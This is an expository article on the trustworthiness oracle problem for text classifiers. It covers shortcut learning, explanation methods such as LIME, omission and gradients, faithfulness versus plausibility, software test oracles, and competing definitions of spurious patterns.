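# The trustworthiness oracle problem for text classifiers, and why checking explanations by hand does not scale

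## Text classifiers, shortcuts, explanations and test oracles

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Other classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories by subject. Developers usually rate a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly in a test set kept out of its training.

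A classifier can assign the correct label for a bad reason. A filter might catch a fraudulent email because of the weekday in its subject line, and that filter will fail when the fraudsters change their schedule. The trustworthiness oracle problem is how to decide whether a classifier had an acceptable basis for a correct prediction. Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, framed the problem this way by combining two older ideas, explanations and test oracles. Machine-learning researchers developed explanations to show what drove a prediction. In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides if an output is acceptable. The usual oracle for a classifier's reasons is a person who reads the explanation and judges it.

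### How a classifier picks up a shortcut

To build a classifier, a developer collects labelled texts and runs a training procedure, which adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as often as possible. The simplest designs have one number per word, and the classifier adds up the numbers for the words it finds in a text. The classifier then outputs a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label.

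Training favours any pattern that predicts the label. The procedure has no information about why a word and a label occur together, so it does not favour a word related to the subject over one that only happens to occur with the label in the training data, provided both predict the label equally well. A classifier that relies on the coincidental word has learned a shortcut, also called a spurious pattern, though researchers disagree about which patterns count as spurious.

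*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the standard example. The researchers took messages from two internet discussion groups, one on Christianity and one on atheism, and trained a support vector machine, a long-established type of classifier, to tell them apart by the single words they contained. It labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly. But when the researchers examined one of its predictions, they found that it was driven by the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" and "Host" come from a header line that records which machine a message came from. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

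So the rule "if the message contains 'Posting', answer atheism" would be right 99 times out of 100 when it applied. The held-out score could not reveal this, because the held-out messages came from the same groups and had the same headers. *LIME*, the April 2016 blog post in which the developers introduced their method, describes a different classifier for the same task, a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) with 92.4% accuracy. "Posting" appears in almost 20% of the test messages too, but only twice in those labelled Christianity. Two unrelated types of classifier relied on the same header, which suggests that the data is at fault.

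The word "Posting" alone cannot account for the 94% accuracy, since nearly four in five messages do not contain it. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from legitimate evidence, but some comes from other shortcuts. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters, which would be just as useless on messages from anywhere else.

### Three ways to get an explanation

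In most of this literature, an explanation is a list of words from the input, each with an importance score that estimates how far the word pushed the classifier towards its prediction. If a classifier only adds up word weights, researchers can read the scores directly. For a random forest or a neural network, they have to estimate the scores from the model's inputs and outputs or from its gradients.

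**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroups. It treats the classifier as a black box and works as follows.

1. List the distinct words of the text.
2. Make a variant of the text by deleting words at random. The number of words to keep is itself random, so some variants are nearly whole and others nearly empty.
3. Run the classifier on the variant and record the probability it gives to the predicted class.
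4. Give the variant a weight according to how close it is to the original text, with near-complete variants counting most.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. Ribeiro and colleagues' timing example uses 5,000 variants.
6. Fit a linear formula, which assigns one coefficient to each word and adds up the coefficients of the words present, so that its values come as close as possible to the recorded probabilities. To keep the list readable, LIME first picks a small number of words, K, and fits coefficients only for those.
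7. Read off the coefficients. They are the importance scores.

LIME chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of *π(z)* × (*f(z)* − *g(z)*)² over all variants *z*, where *f(z)* is the classifier's probability for *z*, *g(z)* is the value of the linear formula and *π(z)* is the closeness weight.

In this example, a spam filter labels the three-word subject line "prize draw Tuesday" as spam. All the probabilities and weights below are invented. Three words allow only seven non-empty variants, so the table can list them all. A 200-word email would have more variants than any computer could try.

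| Variant | Filter's spam probability (invented) | Closeness weight (invented) | Value of the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize draw Tuesday | 0.93 | 1 | 0.90 |
| prize Tuesday | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| draw Tuesday | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| prize draw | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Tuesday | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| prize | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| draw | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The best-fitting formula is 0.10, plus 0.50 if "Tuesday" is present, plus 0.25 if "prize" is present, plus 0.05 if "draw" is present. The explanation is the list of these words and their weights. A person reading it would want to know why "Tuesday" has the largest weight. Perhaps whoever assembled the training data collected most of the spam on a Tuesday.

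The formula misses every probability in the table by three or four hundredths because the effect of a word in the filter depends on which other words are present. The word "draw" raises the probability when both other words are there and lowers it slightly when only one is. A linear formula has to average over such interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the size of the misfit can be measured and could be shown to the user along with the list. Users can also check the coefficients by hand. In the random-forest example from the *LIME* post, the forest gave a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the header words "Host" and "NNTP" had scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both should leave 0.31, and the forest's new probability was close to that, so the correct label had depended on two words in the header.

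Because the deletions are random, two runs of LIME on the same text can return different lists. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) says LIME remains popular despite this instability because it is fast and works with any classifier.

**Word omission** is simpler. It deletes one word at a time from the full text, reruns the classifier, and scores the word by the drop in the predicted class's probability. In the invented subject line, deleting "Tuesday" lowers the probability from 0.93 to 0.36, a score of 0.57; "prize" scores 0.32 and "draw" 0.12. The order matches LIME's, but the scores differ because omission only tests texts with one word removed.

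Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, points out that omission has a weakness because it estimates each word's contribution independently of the others. Suppose that either "Posting" or "Host" is enough by itself to produce a classifier's prediction. Deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both words score zero and the shortcut doesn't appear in the explanation. LIME is more likely to reveal it, since some of its random variants leave out both words. Omission also has to run the classifier again for every word, which takes a lot of computation on long texts.

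**Gradient methods** score words using the network's internal computation. A neural network turns each word into a row of numbers and computes its output from them. The slope of the output with respect to each number measures how fast the predicted class's score would change if that number changed slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives all the slopes. Researchers combine the slopes in a word's row into a single score, but they differ on how. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) tests two versions, one using the average of the slopes and the other using the length of the vector they form. Only the average can be negative, and a negative score marks a word that counts against the label.

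Gradients take little compute, but they require access to the network's internals and do not apply to a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. A gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. When a network is already almost certain, such changes barely affect its output, so a decisive word can get a tiny score. A refinement called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank reference input to the actual text. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list it among the methods that researchers have applied to BERT, a language model on which text classifiers are often built.

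Nguyen compared all three methods on the Christianity and atheism task by deleting words in order of their importance scores and measuring what share had to be deleted before a small neural network changed its label. Deleting words in random order took 89%. LIME needed 53% with 500 variants but only 26% with 5,000, omission needed 27%, and gradients needed 22%. On film reviews, all three needed only 6% or 7%, with LIME again using 5,000 variants. Nguyen suggests that this is because a word like "terrific" can determine a review's sentiment, whereas evidence about a topic is spread over many words. In a 200-word newsgroup message, 22% to 27% is about fifty words, so a list of the top six or ten, which is about as many as a person will read, omits most of them.

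### Plausible is not the same as faithful

An explanation can be good in two separate ways. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised many researchers for conflating the two, often without saying which they were measuring. The table illustrates the difference with imaginary explanations for a message that a classifier has correctly labelled as atheism.

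| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The classifier relied on "atheist" and "belief"; the list shows "atheist" and "belief" | The classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host"; the list shows "atheist" and "belief" |
| **Implausible** | The classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host"; the list shows "Posting" and "Host" | The classifier relied on "atheist" and "belief"; the list shows "Posting" and "Host" |

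Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup explanation belongs in the bottom-left cell, and it was useful because it looked wrong. The top-right cell is more worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is persuasive but false, it may well be worse than no explanation.

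People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not settle the question either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting errors, because the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, but the highlighted words would not explain what the model did.

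Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, on the classifier. The common approach, erasure, is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the prediction's score falls, or to keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same. Nguyen's deletion count is a test of this kind. These tests can disagree. Yang and colleagues cite work showing that explanations that score best on one erasure measure can score worst on another, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that a perfectly faithful explanation would ever exist, since any summary of a complicated process loses something. They proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs, rather than simply whether it is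 faithful.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced the difficulty of judging outputs long before anyone explained a classifier. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) describes a test as consisting of an input, the program, the output, and an oracle that decides whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, the function quickly returns "no", but to check that answer the oracle needs the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. That rule is easy to supply. The oracle problem is that for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out takes a lot of work.

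William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues. By 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker had proposed checking "non-testable programs" against a pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately whose output should match. Barr and colleagues observe that automatic generation of test inputs had advanced a great deal over nearly four decades, while automatic checking of outputs lagged behind and became the bottleneck. Generating more inputs makes this worse, because each one produces another output for someone to check.

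Testers can judge a program without a full set of right answers. An assertion states a condition that every acceptable output must meet. For example, any year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4. A metamorphic relation compares two runs of the same program. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, illustrate it with a search engine. Nobody knows how many results "software" should return, but it should return more than "software testing". They apply the idea to language models that classify sentiment, where changing "I'm so tired" to "I'm so exhausted" should not change the label. One could test the newsgroup classifier in the same way, by removing the headers and checking that the labels don't change, but the tester would first have to suspect the headers.

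All of these are partial. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, and they note that in general an oracle cannot be both. When no automatic oracle will do, the last resort is a person, who brings unwritten expectations and knowledge of the field. Barr and colleagues call the resulting burden the human oracle cost problem. Of the 694 publications they collected for their survey, only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle is available. Most of the remedies in those papers give the person less to do, by using fewer test cases, shorter ones, or inputs that look like real data and so take less time to understand. Some researchers gave the checking to crowds of paid online workers, but had trouble presenting the task in a way the workers could follow.

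Language models have since been used in place of the person. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a model writes the oracle or acts as one, and found that just over half reach their verdicts without a specification of correct behaviour. Such verdicts are harder to defend if someone challenges them. People's verdicts have a related weakness. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, because one engineer's idea of acceptable behaviour may differ from another's, or from a user's.

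*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) counts machine-learning components among the systems where the oracle problem is most severe. For a text classifier's labels, though, developers have largely avoided the problem. Someone labels the test set once, and a computer can then compare any number of classifiers with those labels in seconds. There is no similar answer key for a classifier's reasons, so a person has to look at what the particular classifier relied on in each text. When the developer retrains the classifier, the test labels still hold, but the explanations may change, and the person's verdicts on them may no longer apply.

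## What makes a pattern valid

Someone who judges an explanation needs a standard for which words a classifier may properly rely on. The newsgroup header "Posting" is an easy case because almost any standard would rule it out. Four other cases are harder, and in each the classifier's label is correct.

- A film-review classifier labels a favourable review positive partly because it contains the name "Spielberg".
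- A moderation classifier labels an abusive comment toxic partly because it contains the word "gay".
- A classifier reads two sentences and decides that the second contradicts the first, partly because the second contains "not". This task is called natural language inference, and the other possible labels are "entailment", for a second sentence that follows from the first, and "neutral".
- A spam filter catches a fraudulent email partly because of a header line that a bulk-mailing program adds to everything it sends. Unlike the newsgroup header, this one will still be there when the filter is in use.

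### Cause and coincidence

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that the two things occur together by chance or because a third thing produces both. On a common view, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The brightness of the night could predict the tides fairly well, although lighting up a beach would not move the sea. That correlation is spurious, but stable and useful. The spam header also fails the causal standard, because deleting it would leave the email just as fraudulent, yet a filter could rely on it successfully for years.

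In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to apply the causal idea to words. Both concern the correct label of a text, not the label a classifier predicts.

- **Probability of necessity.** Take texts that contain the word and have the label, and replace the word with a random one that fits. This is the chance that the label changes.
- **Probability of sufficiency.** Take texts that have neither the word nor the label, and put the word in. This is the chance that the text acquires the label.

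A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, but the word "not" can be necessary without being sufficient. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" followed by "The differential will not grow". Without "not" there is no contradiction, so even a perfect reader has to use the word. But adding "not" to a sentence does not reliably produce a contradiction. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that this may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost any word.

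Many researchers nevertheless treat negation as a shortcut, because of how the training data was written. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of contradiction. Paid online workers had written the second sentence of each pair, and the easiest way to contradict the first sentence is to negate it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about a boy in a large pool, paired with "Nobody is in a pool". In the data behind that example, every sentence containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". The habit depends on who is writing. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most closely tied to contradiction were all negations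 in the part that lay people wrote, but only one of the top three was a negation in the part that experts wrote.

So "not" is associated with contradiction partly because of what it means and partly because of how the workers wrote. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" has learned the workers' habit, while one that combines "not" with the rest of both sentences has learned the task. Joshi and colleagues object only to the first. But "not" could have the highest importance score in either classifier, so a person reading the scores could not tell the two apart.

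Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a more extreme position. They assume that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label, which makes every correlation between one word and a label spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests this against a toy world of restaurant reviews, in which each sentence names a food and then praises or criticises it. Suppose the reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The four combinations then have these probabilities, where *α* measures the strength of the preference:

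| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Pizza** | (1 + *α*)/4 | (1 − *α*)/4 |
| **Sushi** | (1 − *α*)/4 | (1 + *α*)/4 |

The share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + *α*)/2, so when *α* is 0.5, "pizza" predicts a positive review with 75% accuracy. Yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence positive. A word can also affect the label without predicting it. For example, half the positive sentences might contain "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative ones contain "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". Then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, although changing either would flip it.

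We therefore cannot tell which words are valid by counting them. Eisenstein also points out that neither the statistical nor the causal view gives any reason to treat negation differently from adjectives such as "delicious", and concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject. In practice, someone has to say what the label would be if the word were different.

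### The standards in published research

Few researchers use the causal definition. Bell and Wang searched the Semantic Scholar database for machine-learning papers matching "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", with at least one citation and a free PDF, and found 713. They screened a random 200 and kept 49, then added 16 that those papers often cited. Each read and coded these 65 papers independently before they agreed on a set of categories. With an assistant, they then screened the remaining 513 and kept 222, for a total of 287. A paper could count under more than one standard.

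| Standard | A valid pattern is one that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | holds on data the model has not seen | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | is relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | does no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | reflects cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

These percentages are approximate. Bell and Wang kept about a quarter of the papers in the first round and 43% in the second. Since the first 200 were a random sample, the difference probably means the screening became looser. The papers also cover image recognition, not only text. Still, a shift of a few points would not bring the causal definition close to the others.

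Authors often switch between standards. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, start their formal definition from correlation without causation. But they also describe spurious features as "non-essential", which concerns relevance, and as liable to change when the data changes, which concerns generalizability. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, complain that researchers often use the term "spurious correlation" without a clear or consistent definition.

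Generalizability is harder to test than it looks because, as Bell and Wang note, researchers rarely specify which data a pattern should generalize to. No pattern holds on every conceivable dataset. The spam header generalizes to future mail from the same senders, and "Spielberg" generalizes as long as his films are good. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) say in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that the correlation between negations such as "not" and contradiction does not hold in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

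Relevance depends on the task. The header is irrelevant if the spam filter is meant to recognise fraudulent writing, but it is good evidence if the filter is meant to keep fraud out of inboxes. Bell and Wang make a similar point with a photograph of an angler holding a tench, a kind of fish. In a well-known image collection the correct label is "tench", and only the fish counts as relevant because the permitted labels don't include "angler". Researchers can also disagree about relevance while using the same words. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for surface patterns that are "not logically necessary" for a task and count negation among the biases they find, whereas Joshi and colleagues classify negation as necessary.

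Harmfulness matters most for the identity word. Bell and Wang accept that mentions of minority groups correlate with online abuse, and that this correlation is stable. A classifier that uses it will do well on new data from the same sites, but it will also penalise people for mentioning who they are. Bell and Wang cite a 2021 study which found that toxicity detectors often rated neutral uses of "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. A developer who judges the pattern only by generalizability has no reason to reject it, unless they also require it to work for each group separately.

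Whether a pattern is human-like depends on which humans are meant. An ordinary reader would ignore the spam header, but a mail administrator might look at it first. Bell and Wang cite evidence that even basic visual perception differs between societies. They also ask why a method should be human-like when the aim is to do better than people.

### Judging one word at a time

All of these standards are hard to apply quickly. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, offer a simpler test. A word's connection with a label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label, and spurious otherwise. They trained simple classifiers on two sets of reviews and two sets of online comments, took the words with the largest weights, and had two annotators sort some of them. The annotators labeled 392 words genuine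 and 321, nearly half, spurious. In the film reviews, "enjoyable" and "boring" were genuine, while "Spielberg" and "Seagal" (a martial-arts actor) were spurious, although "Seagal" had a larger weight than "failure".

The annotators agreed on about 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements came from slang and abbreviations. This agreement shows only that two people shared a sense of which words ought to matter, not that the genuine words will keep predicting the label.

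Wang and Culotta also tried to predict the verdicts automatically. For each word, they looked for a very similar context with a different word in its place and checked whether the label changed. They matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin", and both were positive. But "it's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and "it's rare to see a movie that" was negative, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. They trained a second classifier on these comparisons, and it separated genuine from spurious words with a score between 0.66 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

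They then removed the words that this second classifier rated most likely to be spurious. On sentences where one of these words pointed to the wrong label, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg, performance rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for Kindle book reviews. On sentences where the word pointed to the right label, performance fell by about 20%. Those sentences were more common, so overall performance fell. A developer who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the spurious words were worth keeping.

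The test is crude because each word gets one verdict, however it is used. Wang and Culotta acknowledge that "joke" is favourable in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes but damning in "This movie is a joke".

Automated oracles measure meaning instead of relying on an annotator. Tung, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, accept the reasons for a correct prediction if the words that contributed most are semantically related to the predicted class. Words are semantically related if they have any connection in meaning or use, as "car" and "wheel" or "penguin" and "Antarctica" do. Semantic similarity is narrower and requires their meanings to overlap. "Desk" and "table" are both similar and related, while "desk" and "chair" are related but not similar. Similarity would be too strict for an oracle, because a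 news story about economics contains many words like "bank" that are not synonyms for "economics". Relatedness also depends on context, so the "bank" of a river would not count.

Relatedness is too broad to be the only test. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" count as related, so an oracle that checked only relatedness could accept "terrible" as a reason for the label "positive". It might also accept an identity word as a reason for the label "hate speech", because a group that is often a target of hate speech is related to it much as penguins are related to Antarctica.

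### Where the verdicts split

None of these researchers ran all the standards on the same words. The verdicts below come from applying each definition to the four cases.

| Standard | "Spielberg" for positive | "gay" for toxic | "not" for contradiction | Lasting header for spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Invalid | Depends on the comment | Valid in combination with other words | Invalid |
| Generalizability | Valid until he makes a bad film | Valid while abusers keep the same targets | Doubtful outside the workers' sentences | Valid |
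| Relevance | Invalid | Depends on the definition of toxicity | Disputed | Depends on the filter's purpose |
| Harmfulness | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Valid unless it blocks honest senders |
| Human-likeness | Invalid | Depends on the comment | Valid | Depends on the person |
| All else equal | Invalid | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| Semantic relatedness | Invalid | Probably valid | Unclear | Invalid |

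Identity words are harder to judge than Wang and Culotta's verdict suggests. They treat the names of ethnic groups as spurious because those groups are victims of abuse and the names are not themselves toxic. But if a comment calls for driving gay people out of town, replacing "gay people" with "pigeons" makes it no longer hateful, so the identity word is necessary in Joshi and colleagues' sense. If another comment calls a footballer a useless idiot and mentions in passing that he is gay, removing "gay" leaves it just as toxic. An oracle with a fixed list of acceptable words would get one of these comments wrong.

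Relatedness is of little use for judging "not", because "contradiction" names a relation between two sentences. Those sentences can be about anything, so the class, unlike "economics", has no vocabulary of its own.

### What a person reading an explanation can judge

A reviewer who checks an explanation by hand sees a text, a predicted class and a short list of words. They usually do not see the training data, the texts the classifier will process in future, or the people it might treat unfairly, so they judge whether they would have used those words themselves. Manual validation therefore tends to judge explanations by human-likeness, even if the developer who asked for it cares about generalization. Reviewers can investigate further, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they counted how often "Posting" appeared in each class, but few people would think to count a word that already looked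 reasonable.

Automated oracles use the same standard. Tung and colleagues say they chose semantic relatedness "to simulate human judgement", and they score their oracle by how often it agrees with people. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) goes further and trains the classifier itself to focus on the words that human annotators marked. In one comment, an ordinary classifier gave most weight to "you", "go" and "back", while the retrained one favoured "hate" and "all", as the annotators had. The paper counts this as an improvement, but "go back" is a common phrase in anti-immigrant abuse, and other annotators might well have marked it.

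A pattern may be useful even if no person would use it. The best-known evidence comes from images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as a photograph that still looks like a panda but that a network labels "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such errors come from patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people. As Buckner (2020) describes their experiments in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, networks trained only on adversarial images did well on new, natural ones. Removing the incomprehensible patterns from the training data made networks less accurate, so a reviewer who insisted on human-like reasons would have discarded patterns that improve prediction.

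Later work has narrowed this finding. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are as useful as ordinary ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn from these patterns, but identifies other adversarial images that don't use them and instead exploit blind spots in one particular network. All of this work concerns images, and words are much easier for people to interpret than pixels, so for text the spam header is probably a better example of a useful pattern that an ordinary reader would reject.

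A defender of manual validation can reply that generalization is what matters and that human judgement is a proxy for it. The philosopher Buckner traces this idea to a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect emeralds to be green after that date. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of which things are alike, and that this sense survived because it helped our ancestors to predict. His answer supports trusting human judgement by default, but it doesn't prove that patterns people would reject will fail to generalize.

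For language, Eisenstein gives a better reason, which is that the meanings of words vary much less between sources than how often the words occur together. Some reviewers may dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as an insult. People know what words mean, so they are good at picking out the connections that are likely to hold across sources.

A pattern can be useful for prediction without being valid. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where the flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern across his vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest. He calls such patterns artifacts, and suggests training several kinds of model to see whether they all find the same pattern. That would catch a quirk of one type of model, but it would not have caught "Posting", which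 both a support vector machine and a random forest relied on because the quirk was in the data.

Human judgement is thus a reasonable proxy for generalization when deciding whether a word's meaning is relevant to the class. It is unreliable for the spam header, which a typical reviewer would reject even though it works, and for "not", which the same reviewer would accept even if the classifier had learned only the workers' habit. Telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

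## The trustworthiness oracle, and why accuracy, confidence and robustness cannot replace it

A standard for valid patterns is useful only if someone can apply it to particular predictions. Cho and Tung's research groups have tried to define this task precisely, starting from a philosophical account of what makes a system trustworthy.

### From a trustworthy system to a trustworthy prediction

The account comes from Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. They define trustworthiness relative to a stakeholder, meaning a person with an interest in the system, and to a context of use. A system is trustworthy exactly when two conditions hold:

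- (a) the system works properly in that context, and
- (b) a stakeholder who came to believe (a) would have a justified belief.

Trust is a person's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system. A judge may put great trust in a racist program for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that works very well. Trustworthiness also depends on the person. Kästner and colleagues suggest that a new cancer detector might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist without insight into it. They deliberately leave "works properly" vague, and add that meeting every written requirement may not be enough. For example, a hiring program has to be fair even if fairness isn't a written requirement.

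Condition (b) is hypothetical, so a system can be trustworthy even if nobody has any belief about it. Cho and colleagues keep the condition hypothetical, but Tung and colleagues shorten it to say that the stakeholder "has justified belief" in the system. This would make a classifier untrustworthy to everyone who has never heard of it. The original definition is better, although nothing later in Tung and colleagues' work depends on the difference.

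The definition changes more when it moves from systems to predictions. Cho and colleagues summarise it as being "right for the right reasons", meaning that the label is correct and an explanation reveals the reasons for it. This narrows condition (a) from how a system works throughout a context to a single label. It also changes whose reasons matter in condition (b), from a person's reasons for believing in the system to the classifier's reasons for its label.

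A driver whose navigation system has worked for ten years has good reasons to believe that it works, even without knowing how it chooses a route. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call this kind of trust extrinsic because it is based on behaviour, and call trust based on an observable reasoning process intrinsic. They accept that both kinds can be warranted. So Kästner's definition does not by itself require anyone to examine a classifier's reasons. That becomes necessary only when the classifier's observable behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

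### The oracle as a function

Tung and colleagues call the thing to be judged an explainable prediction, which is a pair *p* = ⟨*ŷ*, *e*⟩, where *ŷ* is the predicted class and *e* is the explanation. For the random forest that relied on newsgroup headers, one such pair would be ⟨atheism, (Host 0.14, NNTP 0.12, …)⟩.

There are three possible cases:

1. The label is wrong.
2. The label is correct because of words that are semantically related to the class.
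3. The label is correct because of words that are not related to it.

A trustworthiness oracle is a function that takes a text and a correct explainable prediction and returns true in case 2 and false in case 3. Cho and colleagues define it more loosely. If an explanation is plausible, their oracle passes it, and "thus the prediction is trustworthy". Real explanations usually mix related and unrelated words, so a working oracle needs a rule for weighing them.

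Both groups exclude wrong predictions, but for different reasons. Cho and colleagues say a wrong prediction is untrustworthy by definition, because the system did not work properly. Tung and colleagues say finding out why the label is wrong matters more than assessing trustworthiness.

Excluding wrong predictions means that the definition ignores about three in five predictions from one of the classifiers that Tung and colleagues use, which sorts social-media posts by the cause of the writer's mental-health problem and has an accuracy of 39.7%. Wrong predictions can also help show why a classifier makes its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one because of the fretboard, and they count that explanation in the classifier's favour. A text that contains a shortcut but doesn't belong to the class the shortcut suggests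 would be even more informative, because a classifier that relies on the shortcut tends to get it wrong. When the prediction is correct, the shortcut and the valid pattern often suggest the same class.

The exclusion also limits where the oracle can work, because someone needs the true label to know that a prediction is correct. Tung and colleagues propose using trustworthiness oracles to monitor classifiers in real time, but true labels are usually unavailable in live use, which is why the classifier is needed. An oracle could still judge whether the explanation looks acceptable, but the prediction might be wrong even if it does.

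Only Cho and colleagues allow a third verdict, "undefined", for cases where the oracle has too little information to decide. They point out that people are sometimes undecided about explanations too, and their own human judges gave this verdict for 14 of 328 predictions. The idea fits older software testing theory. In their survey, Barr and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function, which may have no answer for some inputs, and they also allow probabilistic oracles, which return a number between 0 and 1. Tung and colleagues adapt their definition from the same survey but require true or false every time. This makes their oracle easier to score, but a guess on a borderline case looks the same as a confident verdict.

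### Trustworthy predictions and trustworthy models

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. Tung and colleagues similarly distinguish between local trustworthiness, which applies to a single prediction, and global trustworthiness, a model's ability to make trustworthy predictions across a broad range of inputs. They study only local trustworthiness, and warn that a model may be untrustworthy even if most of its observed predictions are trustworthy. Cho and colleagues are less cautious and say that averaging the verdicts over many test cases gives the model's trustworthiness.

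An average can hide a rare shortcut. Suppose a shortcut decides 2% of a classifier's correct predictions. Someone who reads the explanations for 50 correct predictions chosen at random has a 36% chance of seeing none that rely on the shortcut. A larger sample makes such a miss less likely. But if texts that trigger the shortcut are more common after deployment, the rate in the test set will be too low, and a larger sample won't correct it because every text still comes from the same collection.

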